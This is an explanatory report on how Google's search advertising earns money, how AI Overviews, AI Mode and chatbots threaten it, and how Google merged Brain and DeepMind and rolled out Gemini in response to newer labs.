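# Google's frontier AI models and its search advertising: leadership changes, distribution and competition from newer labs

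## How search advertising earns money and why AI answers threaten it

Google is an American technology company that runs the world's most widely used search engine, along with the Android phone system, the Chrome browser, YouTube and a cloud-computing business. Its parent, Alphabet, is a holding company created in 2015. Almost all of Alphabet's revenue comes from Google, and about half comes from search advertising. In 2023, Google combined two research groups to form Google DeepMind, the division that builds its AI models, including the Gemini family.

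OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Both companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and neither had an existing business to protect when it started. Google is an incumbent, an established firm with a large, profitable business that a new technology may displace. Whether Google can keep up with these newer labs and keep that business depends first on how search makes money.

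### The ad auction

Every query, meaning a question or search that a user enters, sets off an auction among the advertisers who want to appear for those words. According to Google's help page for advertisers, each location on the page has its own auction, so ads above the links do not compete directly with ads lower down. An advertiser bids the most it would pay for one click. Google then calculates a score, called Ad Rank, from that bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the likely effect of extras such as a phone number, and the context: the search terms, the user's location and device, the time, and the other results on the page. Ad Rank decides the order of the ads, and an ad that misses a minimum threshold does not appear.

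The advertiser usually pays only when a user clicks, and usually pays less than it bid. Google charges the smallest amount that would clear the Ad Rank threshold and beat the ad immediately below. If no other ad qualifies, the advertiser pays a minimum called the reserve price. In Google's example, an advertiser that needs about $2.01 to stay ahead pays that amount whether it bid $3 or $5.

In an example with invented numbers, three insurers compete for two ad positions on the query "car insurance quote". For simplicity, each insurer's Ad Rank is its bid multiplied by a quality score out of ten.

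| Insurer | Bid per click | Quality | Ad Rank | Position | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $8.00 | 4 | 32 | Second | $6.25 |
| B | $6.00 | 9 | 54 | First | $3.56 |
| C | $5.00 | 5 | 25 | None | – |

B takes the top position although A bids more. B pays the bid it needs to match A's score of 32 with a quality of 9, which is 32 ÷ 9, or $3.56 per click (leaving out the extra cent). A must match C's score of 25 with a quality of 4, so it pays 25 ÷ 4, or $6.25. A pays more for a worse position because its ad is of lower quality. If 1,000 people enter the query, and 50 click on B and 20 on A, Google earns $178 from B and $125 from A. The total is $303, or about 30 cents per query. The industry calls this advertising revenue per query "monetization".

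Economists call this design a generalized second-price auction. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second-Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2006) showed that advertisers do not generally do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. Suppose a click is worth $6 to B, and the second position draws 40 clicks instead of 20. B would gain about $129 by bidding low and taking second place at $2.78 a click, compared with $122 in first place. Bids therefore depend partly on how many clicks each position gets, so redesigning the page can change what advertisers bid as well as how often users click.

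### Why a few kinds of query earn most of the money

How much an advertiser can afford to bid for a click depends on how likely the visitor is to buy and how much the sale earns. An insurer that makes $300 from a new customer and signs up one visitor in twenty can pay up to $15 for a click. A shop that makes $5 on a phone case and sells to the same share of visitors can pay up to 25 cents. Nobody bids much for a user who wants to know the date of a treaty, because that user is not about to buy anything. Revenue therefore comes mostly from searches that are likely to lead soon to a large purchase, such as those for insurance, travel, loans and more expensive goods.

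The price of each ad depends on the ad ranked below it, so Google earns a lot from a query only when several advertisers bid on it. If A and C dropped out of the example, B would pay only the reserve price.

The treaty question still has some value to Google because it keeps people in the habit of using its search engine, and they will later look for a flight or a mortgage. This also helps explain why Google pays for default placement, which makes it the search engine a phone or browser uses unless the user changes it.

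### What an AI answer does to clicks and costs

Google shows searchers AI-written text in two forms. AI Overviews are summaries above the links on the ordinary results page. AI Mode is a conversational form of Search in which a model answers questions and follow-ups. ChatGPT and similar assistants give the same sort of answer outside Google.

A user who finds an AI answer sufficient has no reason to click on anything, including ads. A follow-up question can replace a new search, along with the ads that search would have shown. If the answer recommends one insurer, the user has less reason to compare several. If a third of the clicks in the example disappeared, revenue would fall from $303 to $202 per thousand queries. To make up the difference, the cost per click, which is the average price an advertiser pays for a click, would have to rise by half. Some rise is plausible because advertisers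 can learn more about what a person wants from a long conversational question, but half would be a large increase.

Research on browsing behaviour supports the first step of this argument, that people stop at the answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed browsing records from a panel of users and found that they clicked on a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. Pages with an Overview also had fewer clicks overall, and users more often ended their browsing session there. This pattern held after statistical adjustment for differences between panelists and for the kinds of query that tend to produce an Overview, but it is still a correlation. A field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, described in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), gives stronger evidence that Overviews cause the change. It followed 1,000 users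 for two weeks and found that Overviews substantially reduced clicks on unpaid links and increased the number of searches that ended without a click.

Google earns nothing from unpaid links, so fewer clicks on them hurt publishers first. Google can limit its own losses by showing Overviews mostly where few ads would have appeared. The best evidence about the effect on ads is what Google has told investors. In October 2026, its executives said that AI Mode still monetizes at a lower rate than traditional search (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). Google gave this as one reason for slower growth in search revenue (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*).

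People may also ask a chatbot instead of searching Google, in which case no search ad auction takes place. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied desktop browsing in the United States and found that people searched Google, Bing and Yahoo less after they started using ChatGPT. The evidence is weaker for existing users. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's search feature to people without accounts, existing users turned to ChatGPT more, but their conventional searches showed no detectable overall change; only households that had searched little before cut back. The study also found that people visited other websites alongside 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. A session can include several questions, so the gap per question is probably wider.

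AI answers also cost more to produce than lists of links. For an ordinary results page, Google searches an index it built in advance and ranks the results. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and each fragment requires another pass through a very large neural network. In AI Mode, the model usually needs search results too, so much of this cost comes on top of the cost of the search. Google does not publish a cost per answer, and no outside estimate is reliable enough to use here. Such estimates have to guess the size of the model, the length of the answer and how fully the chips are in use, and those from ChatGPT's first months are out of date because chips and models have become much cheaper to run.

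The two problems affect different queries. Lost clicks are the problem for "car insurance quote", because 30 cents of revenue would easily cover an answer that cost a cent. The treaty question brings in no revenue, so the full cost of answering it is a loss.

### Arrow's replacement effect

Economists were arguing about firms in this position long before search engines existed. In 1962 the American economist Kenneth Arrow compared what a monopolist and a competitive firm would each gain from the same invention. The monopolist gains less, because the new profit partly replaces a profit that it already had. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect. With invented figures:

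- An incumbent earns $100 million a year from its old product and would earn $120 million from the new one, so innovating brings it $20 million.
- A newcomer with no old product would gain the whole $120 million.

If the invention cost the equivalent of $50 million a year, the newcomer would pay for it and the incumbent would not. When a firm's new product takes sales from its old one, business writers call it cannibalization.

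As Gilbert (2006) explained in *Where Are We in the Competition-Innovation Debate?*, Arrow's model covers only inventions that make an existing product cheaper to manufacture, and it assumes the monopolist faces no competition, even in the new technology. An AI answer is a new product, and a firm that owns both old and new products can sell each where it earns most. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist in this position can have the stronger incentive to innovate. Google, for example, can keep a page full of ads for insurance queries and give full answers to questions about treaties. This option is worth much less if users come to expect a full answer to everything. Gilbert concluded that Arrow's ranking, in which the monopolist has the weaker incentive, is most likely to hold when the new product makes the old one obsolete.

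The more damaging objection is to the assumption that the monopolist is shielded from competition. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a newcomer can get the invention if the incumbent does not. We can keep the figures above and assume that if the newcomer wins, the two firms compete and prices fall, leaving the incumbent with $40 million and the newcomer with $60 million. The newcomer would then pay up to $60 million for the invention, while the incumbent would pay up to $80 million, the difference between the $120 million it would earn with the invention and the $40 million it would earn without it. A monopolist under threat can thus have more reason to innovate than its challenger, because the two firms would together earn only $100 million, less than the $120 million the monopolist would earn alone.

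This result also needs strong conditions, which Gilbert listed: the firm that spends most must be nearly certain to win, its patent must shut everyone else out, and there must be no other way into the market. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that the incumbent again invests less than the challenger if spending only improves the odds of success and the invention is good enough to make the old technology irrelevant. But when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, Gilbert found plausible numerical cases in which the incumbent invests more than twice as much as the challenger.

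Google does not meet the conditions for keeping rivals out. Several companies already sell capable models and no patent stops them, so Google cannot keep AI answers off the market by buying the technology. Gilbert and Newbery's way of counting lost profit still applies. The replacement effect includes only the profit that Google would have kept if it had done nothing. If a user would otherwise have taken a query to ChatGPT, Google would have lost the ad revenue from that query even without AI Mode.

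Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, links a firm's incentive to innovate to whether sales are contestable, meaning that they move to whichever firm offers customers more. When habit or the trouble of switching keeps customers in place, a firm has less to gain from innovating and less to fear from rivals. On this view, the strength of Google's position in phones and browsers affects both its revenue and how urgently it needs a better model.

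### Christensen's innovator's dilemma

Arrow's incumbent correctly calculates that innovation would earn it little. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), Harvard Business School professor Clayton Christensen described firms that fail even though they could have responded. He based the theory mainly on hard disk drive makers in the 1970s and 1980s. Good managers listen to their best customers and invest in the products with the highest margins. An entrant then offers a product that is worse by the usual standards but simpler, cheaper or more convenient. According to the World Economic Forum's (2016) summary of Christensen's later restatement, the entrant starts with customers the incumbent neglects or with people who had not been buying at all. The incumbent sees little profit in these customers and ignores them. The entrant's product then improves until the incumbent's main customers want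 it too.

Early chatbots fit part of this description, since they made factual errors, carried no ads and were convenient. A Google manager deciding where to put the next hundred engineers could expect far more revenue, and sooner, from a small improvement to the ad auction than from a chatbot.

The main objection is that the pattern is rare. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested it in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), using 77 cases that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had given as examples. They consulted one or more industry experts on each case and looked for four elements: the incumbents were steadily improving their products, the improvements had gone beyond what customers needed, the incumbents were able to respond, and they floundered. Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. In 78% the products had not gone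 beyond customers' needs, in 39% the experts doubted that the incumbents could have responded, and in 38% the incumbents did not flounder. Individual experts may have misjudged their cases, but King and Baatartogtokh argued that the result was too lopsided for a few such errors to change it.

In one of the 77 cases, internet search engines replaced printed directories such as the Yellow Pages. The experts saw no sign that directories had become better than people needed, and one thought the publishers had no response that made economic sense. Google is better placed than those publishers were, since it has its own models, its own chips and billions of users. The theory's second element, that products become better than people need, looks as doubtful for Google as it was for the directories, because it is hard to argue that search results had become too good. Christensen's theory is more useful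 here as a warning about how a profitable firm divides its money and staff than as a forecast that Google will fail.

### Four measures of competing while protecting

Four numbers matter most in judging whether Google is competing on models while protecting its advertising.

- Model rank is the place of Google's best available model on independent tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one score, its Intelligence Index. Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable, so the useful figure is the gap to the best rival on the same version. A lead that lasts three weeks counts for less than a place near the top through several rounds of releases.
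- Search revenue growth is the change from the same quarter a year earlier. It mixes the number of queries with the revenue from each. If queries rise by 15% and revenue per query falls by 5%, revenue still grows by about 9%, and the growth hides the weaker monetization.
- Profit shows whether the revenue survives the cost of the answers. Alphabet does not report a separate profit for Search. Accounting rules also spread the cost of a data centre over years, so free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips, can fall well before operating profit does.
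- User share is Google's portion of all the questions that people put to search engines and AI assistants. No one measures this directly. Companies publish counts of weekly or monthly users instead, and those counts treat a person who opened an app once the same as a person who relies on it every day.

A firm managing both tasks would stay near the top of the index, keep its share of users as they moved from links to answers, increase its search revenue, and maintain its profit after the cost of the models. If Google's models ranked high but its search revenue shrank, it would be competing at the expense of its main business. If Google instead held AI answers back to protect its ads, the problem would be harder to spot, because revenue and profit could look healthy for several years while users moved to other services. The loss would appear first in its share of users.

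## The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind after ChatGPT

Google was withholding AI answers from the public well before ChatGPT existed. By 2022 it owned two leading AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, each of which had built a chatbot that was not open to general use. ChatGPT's success led Google to release a chatbot within four months and merge the two laboratories within five.

### DeepMind's terms inside Google

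Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to work towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people across most intellectual tasks. They sold it to Google in January 2014, turning down a higher offer from Facebook, now Meta, according to Fortune. Google already had an in-house lab in California, Google Brain, which the engineer Jeff Dean had helped start in 2011. DeepMind ran as a separate company inside Alphabet, while Brain belonged to Google itself, according to The Verge's *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*. The two labs became rivals, The Next Web reported.

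DeepMind's founders also wanted a say in how Google would use their work, and Google promised them an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Google never named the board's members. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine of The Economist, that the companies had signed an agreement giving such a board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Neither company has published the agreement, so the board's exact powers are unknown.

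DeepMind's managers then spent years negotiating for greater independence. The options included a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind non-profit groups use, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Singh (2021) summarised in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*. DeepMind's founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build, according to the same report as quoted by The Verge Today. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would still review DeepMind's work.

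Google had more leverage because it was covering DeepMind's losses, which came to £477 million in 2019. Even after the talks failed, however, DeepMind remained separate enough to run its own language-model projects, and Google kept funding similar ones at Brain.

### Why Google did not release a chatbot first

In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, a neural network design that processes a whole passage at once and calculates how strongly each word bears on the others. Earlier language models worked through words mostly in order, which made training slow. Engineers can spread a transformer's training over many chips, which made far larger models practical. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all build on the design.

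Google adopted the transformer quickly where it suited the existing business. In October 2019 it added BERT, a transformer model, to Search to interpret what people typed, and said the change would affect about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. BERT improved the links users saw without moving the ads. Google was slower to release chatbots. Its researchers described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but outsiders could try LaMDA only in a limited demonstration. DeepMind described its own chatbot, Sparrow, in September 2022.

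One explanation, from the commentator Bouchard, is that Google kept its conversational models internal partly because they might take business from Search. Arrow's replacement effect predicts the same thing. No rival offered a good chatbot in 2021, so most of the queries that a Google chatbot attracted would have come from Google's own search engine. But the evidence is indirect, since the motive is inferred from Google's business model. BERT fits this explanation, but it also fits the simpler one that Google released whatever worked reliably.

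People who were at Google mostly say they feared giving wrong answers under a trusted name. Dean told a staff meeting in December 2022 that Google was moving more cautiously than a small start-up because it had more reputation to lose, according to CNBC. Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, said in early 2023 that Google had hesitated because it did not think its chatbot "was really ready for a product yet", according to ITPro's *Google's latest warning over generative AI shows that ChatGPT has it cornered*. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer and LaMDA papers, left in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, and later blamed the brand risk that large companies face. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told an audience at Stanford in December 2025 that the company had invested too little after the transformer paper and had been too scared to release chatbots because they say dumb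 things.

Executives have a reason to prefer this account, because caution sounds better than protecting a monopoly's profits. But Shazeer, who had left the company and was criticising it, gave much the same reason. Meta had also just run into this danger with Galactica, a science chatbot it put online in November 2022. It withdrew the public demonstration after three days, when users showed that the chatbot made up facts.

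The timing of Google's change of course fits both explanations. After ChatGPT's release, Google stood to lose queries whether or not it had its own chatbot, so holding back no longer protected its revenue. ChatGPT also showed that the public would tolerate a chatbot that made mistakes, which lowered the risk to Google's reputation. The two fears overlap, since people bring their valuable queries to Google because they trust its results.

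Another explanation is that Google divided its effort. David Luan, who had worked at both OpenAI and Brain, gave this account in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*. GPT-3 was OpenAI's 2020 large language model. In Luan's view, as the podcast later summarised it to Dean, OpenAI was willing to stake everything on one project, while Brain gave everyone a quota of computing power. Dean told the podcast in February 2026 that he somewhat agreed, and that he had written a one-page memo "saying we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources". Brain had a language-model project, other teams in Brain and Google Research were building models that handled both images and text, and DeepMind had its own versions of both. Dean thought this divided the best people as well as the chips.

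Two models from the spring of 2022 give an idea of the cost. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, published in March, examined how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a model's size, measured in parameters (the adjustable values inside the network), and the amount of training text, measured in tokens (word fragments). It concluded that the two should grow in proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. Days later, Google Research published PaLM, a much larger model trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

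| | Chinchilla (DeepMind) | PaLM (Google Research) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 540 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 780 billion |
| Tokens per parameter | 20 | 1.4 |
| Approximate training operations | 5.9 × 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Score on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects | 68% | 69% |

The number of operations in training is about six times the parameters multiplied by the tokens, so PaLM took roughly four times as much computing power as Chinchilla for almost the same score. That score comes from only one test, and PaLM was strong at reasoning problems and code. Its training probably began before DeepMind had finished the Chinchilla paper, so a single laboratory might have made the same choice. Even so, Google was paying for two large training programmes that followed different rules.

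Divided effort helps explain why Google's models were weaker than they might have been, but not why the public had no access to them, since both laboratories had a working chatbot. The best-supported explanation for that is fear that the chatbots would give wrong answers. Concern for search revenue probably contributed, but no public statement from the people who made the decision shows how much.

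### The code red and Bard

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within three weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", which *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) compared to pulling the fire alarm. *Google faces chatbot challenge to search dominance* (Hemmadi, 2022) reported that one executive called the response make or break for the company. In the week ChatGPT went viral, Hassabis told his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, "This is war," according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026).

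Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, changed plans and asked the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, to help. A New York Times article reposted by Ad-Wise (2023) described a slide presentation with plans to unveil more than 20 new products that year and to demonstrate a version of Search with chatbot features.

On 6 February 2023 Pichai announced Bard, an "experimental conversational A.I. service" built on LaMDA, as Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, presented a chatbot version of its Bing search engine the next day. A sample answer in Google's advertisement for Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Astronomers had taken one with another telescope in 2004. Reuters reported the error on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, cutting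 its market value by about $100 billion.

Investors had more to react to than the one wrong answer often blamed for the fall. Microsoft had just presented a direct challenge to Search, and Google's event in Paris that day had offered little in reply. The episode still supports the executives who had worried about Google's reputation, since ChatGPT regularly made similar mistakes with little harm to OpenAI.

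Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 16 weeks after ChatGPT's release. Brain and DeepMind were still separate then.

### One laboratory under Hassabis

Pichai announced the merger on 20 April 2023. The new unit, Google DeepMind, combined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research. Hassabis wrote in a memo to staff that the work needed greater speed and closer collaboration, and that the company had to "simplify the way we make decisions" (Google DeepMind, 2023). He became chief executive of the combined laboratory, a post Google ended in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a long-serving DeepMind researcher, would lead a new scientific board with members from both sides. Dean became Google's chief scientist and gave up his management role, according to *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023).

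Two years after losing its bid for independence, DeepMind was part of Google's main business. But its founder now ran the project that business depended on, with the people and chips of both laboratories.

Joint work had started before the formal merger. Hassabis wrote in his memo that he had been coordinating for months with Pichai, Dean and James Manyika, another senior Google executive. Dean traces the Gemini project to a memo he wrote proposing a single model that would handle text, images and other material from the start. He chose the name, Latin for "twins", because two organisations were coming together.

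The merger left some model-building teams in Google Research. Pichai moved them into Google DeepMind in April 2024, according to File Hippo's *Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models* (2024). Changes to product leadership followed in October 2024. Until then, Prabhakar Raghavan had run Search, advertising and the Gemini app, the chatbot called Bard until February 2024. He was therefore responsible for both Google's main source of profit and a product that might take queries away from Search.

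That month Google moved the app's team to DeepMind and put Nick Fox, who had long worked in the search organisation, in charge of Search and ads. Raghavan became chief technologist. Platformer's *Google shuffles the search deck* described the move as another step in bringing research and products together so that Google could improve them faster, but cautioned against reading too much into it because Google reorganises so often.

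Christensen had advised incumbents to put a disruptive product in a separate unit, so that its managers would not have to compete with a far more profitable business for staff and money. The change gave the Gemini app something close to that arrangement, but AI answers inside Search stayed with the executive responsible for ads.

### What the merger changed

The clearest change was that Google had a single flagship model family, Gemini, from December 2023. Before the merger, Google Research had LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind had Chinchilla and related models. PaLM 2 came out in May 2023, only three weeks after the merger, so most of the work on it must have been done earlier. Hassabis has said that a main reason for having one family was that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects. He said this in an interview covered by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini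 boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

The merger put the two laboratories' projects under one management, which could favour giving computing power to a single large training run over dividing it into many small quotas. But DeepMind still shared Google's data centres with Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and Hassabis's account does not make clear who divided the chips among them. A DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that Google usually responds to underperformance with a large reorganisation and "a reallocation of compute and priorities". If that is right, DeepMind's share of the chips depended on decisions made above it.

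Google also began to release models much sooner after announcing them.

| Model | Announced | First broad public access | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | May 2021 | March 2023, in Bard | 22 months |
| Gemini 1.0 | May 2023 | December 2023 | 7 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | April 2024 | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | December 2024 | December 2024 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | March 2025 | None |

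Google announced Gemini 1.0 while it was still training the model, so the seven-month gap includes development time. In The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026), Hassabis linked the faster pace to the merger and a more entrepreneurial way of working.

But the merger only partly explains why Google became more willing to release its models. After long holding LaMDA back, Google released it to the public in Bard a month before the merger, which suggests that competition had already had an effect. The merger also didn't help Google catch up quickly. Gemini 1.0 arrived a year after ChatGPT, and its largest version reached the public only in February 2024, almost 11 months after OpenAI's GPT-4. The merger probably did more to improve the models, by putting the best researchers and enough chips behind one project.

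The benefit of a single project did not show clearly until late 2025, when Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" of his own (Goldman, 2025). But with a single project, no second laboratory is pursuing a different plan if the first one chooses badly. By August 2026 Google was catching up again, and DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory had given too little priority to coding.

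## AI Overviews, AI Mode and search revenue

When Nick Fox took charge of Search and advertising in October 2024, American users had been seeing AI Overviews for five months. Google had overcome its reluctance to publish AI-written text under its own name, but it still had to decide how much of the results page to give to AI answers and where to put the ads. Over the next two years it extended AI answers to billions of users and encouraged them to ask longer questions. Search revenue grew faster for most of that time, but growth slowed sharply in the third quarter of 2026. Google's executives attributed the slowdown partly to AI Mode.

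### How AI Overviews work

When someone runs an ordinary search, Google's software determines whether an AI Overview, a written summary, would help. If so, it sends the query and a set of pages from Google's index to a version of Gemini, which writes a few sentences or a short list from those pages and links to some of them. For a complicated question, the software splits the query into parts and searches for all of them at once, which Google calls query fan-out. Working from retrieved pages makes the model less likely to make up facts, though it can still repeat errors from those pages.

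Ads can appear above, below or inside an AI Overview. Google chooses the ads inside it by matching advertisers against both the query and the text of the answer. In an example from Google, a person asks why a swimming pool has turned green and how to clean it. Few advertisers would bid on a question about green water, but the answer recommends vacuuming the pool, so a seller of pool vacuums has a reason to bid.

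Google is also using AI to place ads on searches that used to return none. Its automated product AI Max finds queries for advertisers. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said AI Max had "unlocked billions of net-new queries", according to AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again*. He meant queries that an advertiser had not reached before. They increase Google's revenue only if advertisers raise their budgets, since an advertiser with a fixed budget would spend less on its usual queries.

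In 2025 advertisers could not bid separately for a place inside an AI Overview or refuse one. They became eligible by letting Google choose queries for them, through AI Max or a similar setting, and Google's reports did not show which clicks came from Overviews. This is one reason advertisers have had trouble working out how AI answers affect their ads.

### AI Mode and the new search box

AI Mode uses the whole page for a conversation. The model usually runs more searches than it would for an Overview, writes a longer answer and keeps track of earlier questions, so a user can follow a list of hotels with "which of those allows dogs?" The page opens with the answer, and ads appear below or within it. On a phone, an ordinary results page for an insurance query can open with several ads above the first link.

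Google added these products in stages.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Google begins an opt-in test of AI summaries in the United States |
| May 2024 | AI Overviews open to all American users |
| October 2024 | Overviews reach more than 100 countries, and ads begin to appear inside them on American phones |
| March 2025 | Google tests AI Mode with paying subscribers |
| May 2025 | AI Mode opens to all American users, and Google starts testing ads in it |
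| August 2025 | AI Mode reaches 180 more countries in English |
| January 2026 | A follow-up question under an Overview can open a conversation in AI Mode |
| May 2026 | Google redesigns the search box for longer questions |

Google had been nervous about AI Overviews, and some of the early answers were plainly wrong. In May 2024, one Overview told a user to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently drawing on an old Reddit joke, and another recommended eating rocks. Liz Reid, the head of Search, listed fixes that month, including using less satire and forum material and showing fewer Overviews for nonsensical queries. Google kept the product, and by July 2025 it had about two billion monthly users.

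In May 2026, Google redesigned its search box for the first time in 25 years, according to Smith (2026, *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine*). The new box expands as the user types, to make room for detailed questions and encourage them. By July, Pichai was describing AI Overviews and AI Mode to investors as "one seamless search experience" (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). AI Mode queries are on average about three times as long as traditional ones, Kanchwala reported in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, and about one in five includes voice, an image or a document, according to Abu-Fadel.

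Longer queries could be worth more to advertisers. Fox told an audience of marketers that he had been shopping for a white, flat charger with a USB-A connector for his cats' water fountain, and that a general ad for chargers would have been no use to him. A seller with exactly that charger would have a good chance of a sale and could bid more for the ad. But if only one seller can match the description, that seller pays only the reserve price. Google therefore gains most from detailed queries when several advertisers can match them, as they can for flights and insurance.

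### Studies of clicks with and without AI answers

Most outside research measures clicks on unpaid links because those are easier to observe. The Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* (2025) used browsing records that 900 American adults agreed to share. In March 2025 they made almost 69,000 Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to a page with a summary and in 15% of visits to a page without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of the pages with a summary, compared with 16% of the others.

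However, the searches that produced AI summaries in Pew's study were different from those that didn't. Google tends to write summaries for questions such as how many ounces are in a pound, and people asking these were unlikely to click on anything even before AI summaries existed. Some of the gap between the 8% and 15% click rates must come from this difference. Google made a similar objection, saying that Pew's set of queries was skewed.

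In *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 34.5%* (2025), Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing software, tried to allow for the difference. It compared click rates on the top unpaid link in March 2024, before the American launch, and March 2025 for 150,000 keywords that produced an Overview and 150,000 informational keywords that did not. The average rate on the keywords without Overviews fell from 5.6% to 3.1%. A proportional fall would have taken the other group from 7.3% to about 4%, but its rate fell to 2.6%, about a third lower. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both groups equally, but not for anything besides Overviews that affected them differently. The field experiment by Agarwal and Sen remains better evidence that Overviews cause the drop.

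Evidence on ads is much thinner. *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2025), by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, covers 3,119 informational search terms from 42 client organisations between June 2024 and September 2025, with about 1.1 million views of paid results. On terms that produced an Overview, the share of ad views that led to a click fell 68%, from 19.7% to 6.3%, and the click rate on unpaid links fell 61%. Brands that an Overview cited received 91% more paid clicks than brands it did not cite.

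The price of a click would have to triple to make up for the drop in ad clicks. The drop cannot be typical of Google's whole business, because total paid clicks kept rising in 2025 and 2026. Seer looked only at informational terms, which carry few ads, and its clients are not a random sample of advertisers. The unpaid click rate also fell by 41% on terms without an Overview, so something besides Overviews was reducing clicks. Brands that an Overview cites may get more clicks simply because they are better known.

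Google's own account is more reassuring. Schindler told investors in April 2025 that AI Overviews monetized at about the same rate as ordinary results. Reid told a Wall Street Journal podcast that October that ad revenue had been relatively stable because people clicked on fewer ads for some queries but also searched more. Both statements are consistent with Seer's figures if most of the lost ad clicks were on queries that had never earned much. Google has not published a breakdown that would show whether this is so, and it has not made the same claim about AI Mode.

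### Search revenue in 2026

Alphabet reports most of this business in a line called "Google Search & other". Its revenue grew by 17% in the last quarter of 2025, when Pichai said that Search had continued to accelerate (*Q4 earnings call*). Growth reached 19% in the first quarter of 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*), then slowed to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Analysts had expected 15% in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). Search revenue that quarter was $63.35 billion, just under half of Alphabet's total of $127.58 billion (Xinhua, 2026, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*).

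Some of the slowdown came from the comparison with 2025, when Search grew slowly early in the year and faster later. Each successive quarter of 2026 was therefore measured against a stronger quarter. The slowdown is smaller when growth is measured over two years.

| Quarter | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Second | 12% | 17% | 31% |
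| Third | 15% | 12% | 28% |

(The last column is calculated from revenue, not from the rounded yearly rates.) If two-year growth had stayed at 31%, third-quarter revenue would have risen by about 14% year over year. Comparison with a stronger quarter a year earlier therefore accounts for about three of the five percentage points of the slowdown. The other two, worth roughly $1.2 billion, are a real weakening. Search revenue was about the same in the third quarter as in the second, while a year earlier it had risen by more than $2 billion between the same two quarters.

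#### Clicks and prices

Alphabet's quarterly filing separates the number of clicks from their price. Paid clicks rose by 8% from a year earlier and cost per click rose by 4%, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. Revenue from clicks is the number of clicks multiplied by the average price, so it should have grown by:

1.08 × 1.04 = 1.123, or about 12%

This matches the reported growth in Search revenue. According to the filing, paid clicks rose by 11% and cost per click by 4% over the first nine months of the year. Clicks rose by only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have risen by about 12% or 13% in the first half. Cost per click rose at about the same rate throughout, so the slowdown came almost entirely from slower growth in clicks.

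That pattern would appear if AI answers gave people less reason to click on ads, but also if advertisers had fewer good offers or Google had shown fewer ads for some other reason. Alphabet counts clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and the Play app store along with those in Search, so a change in any of these could move the total.

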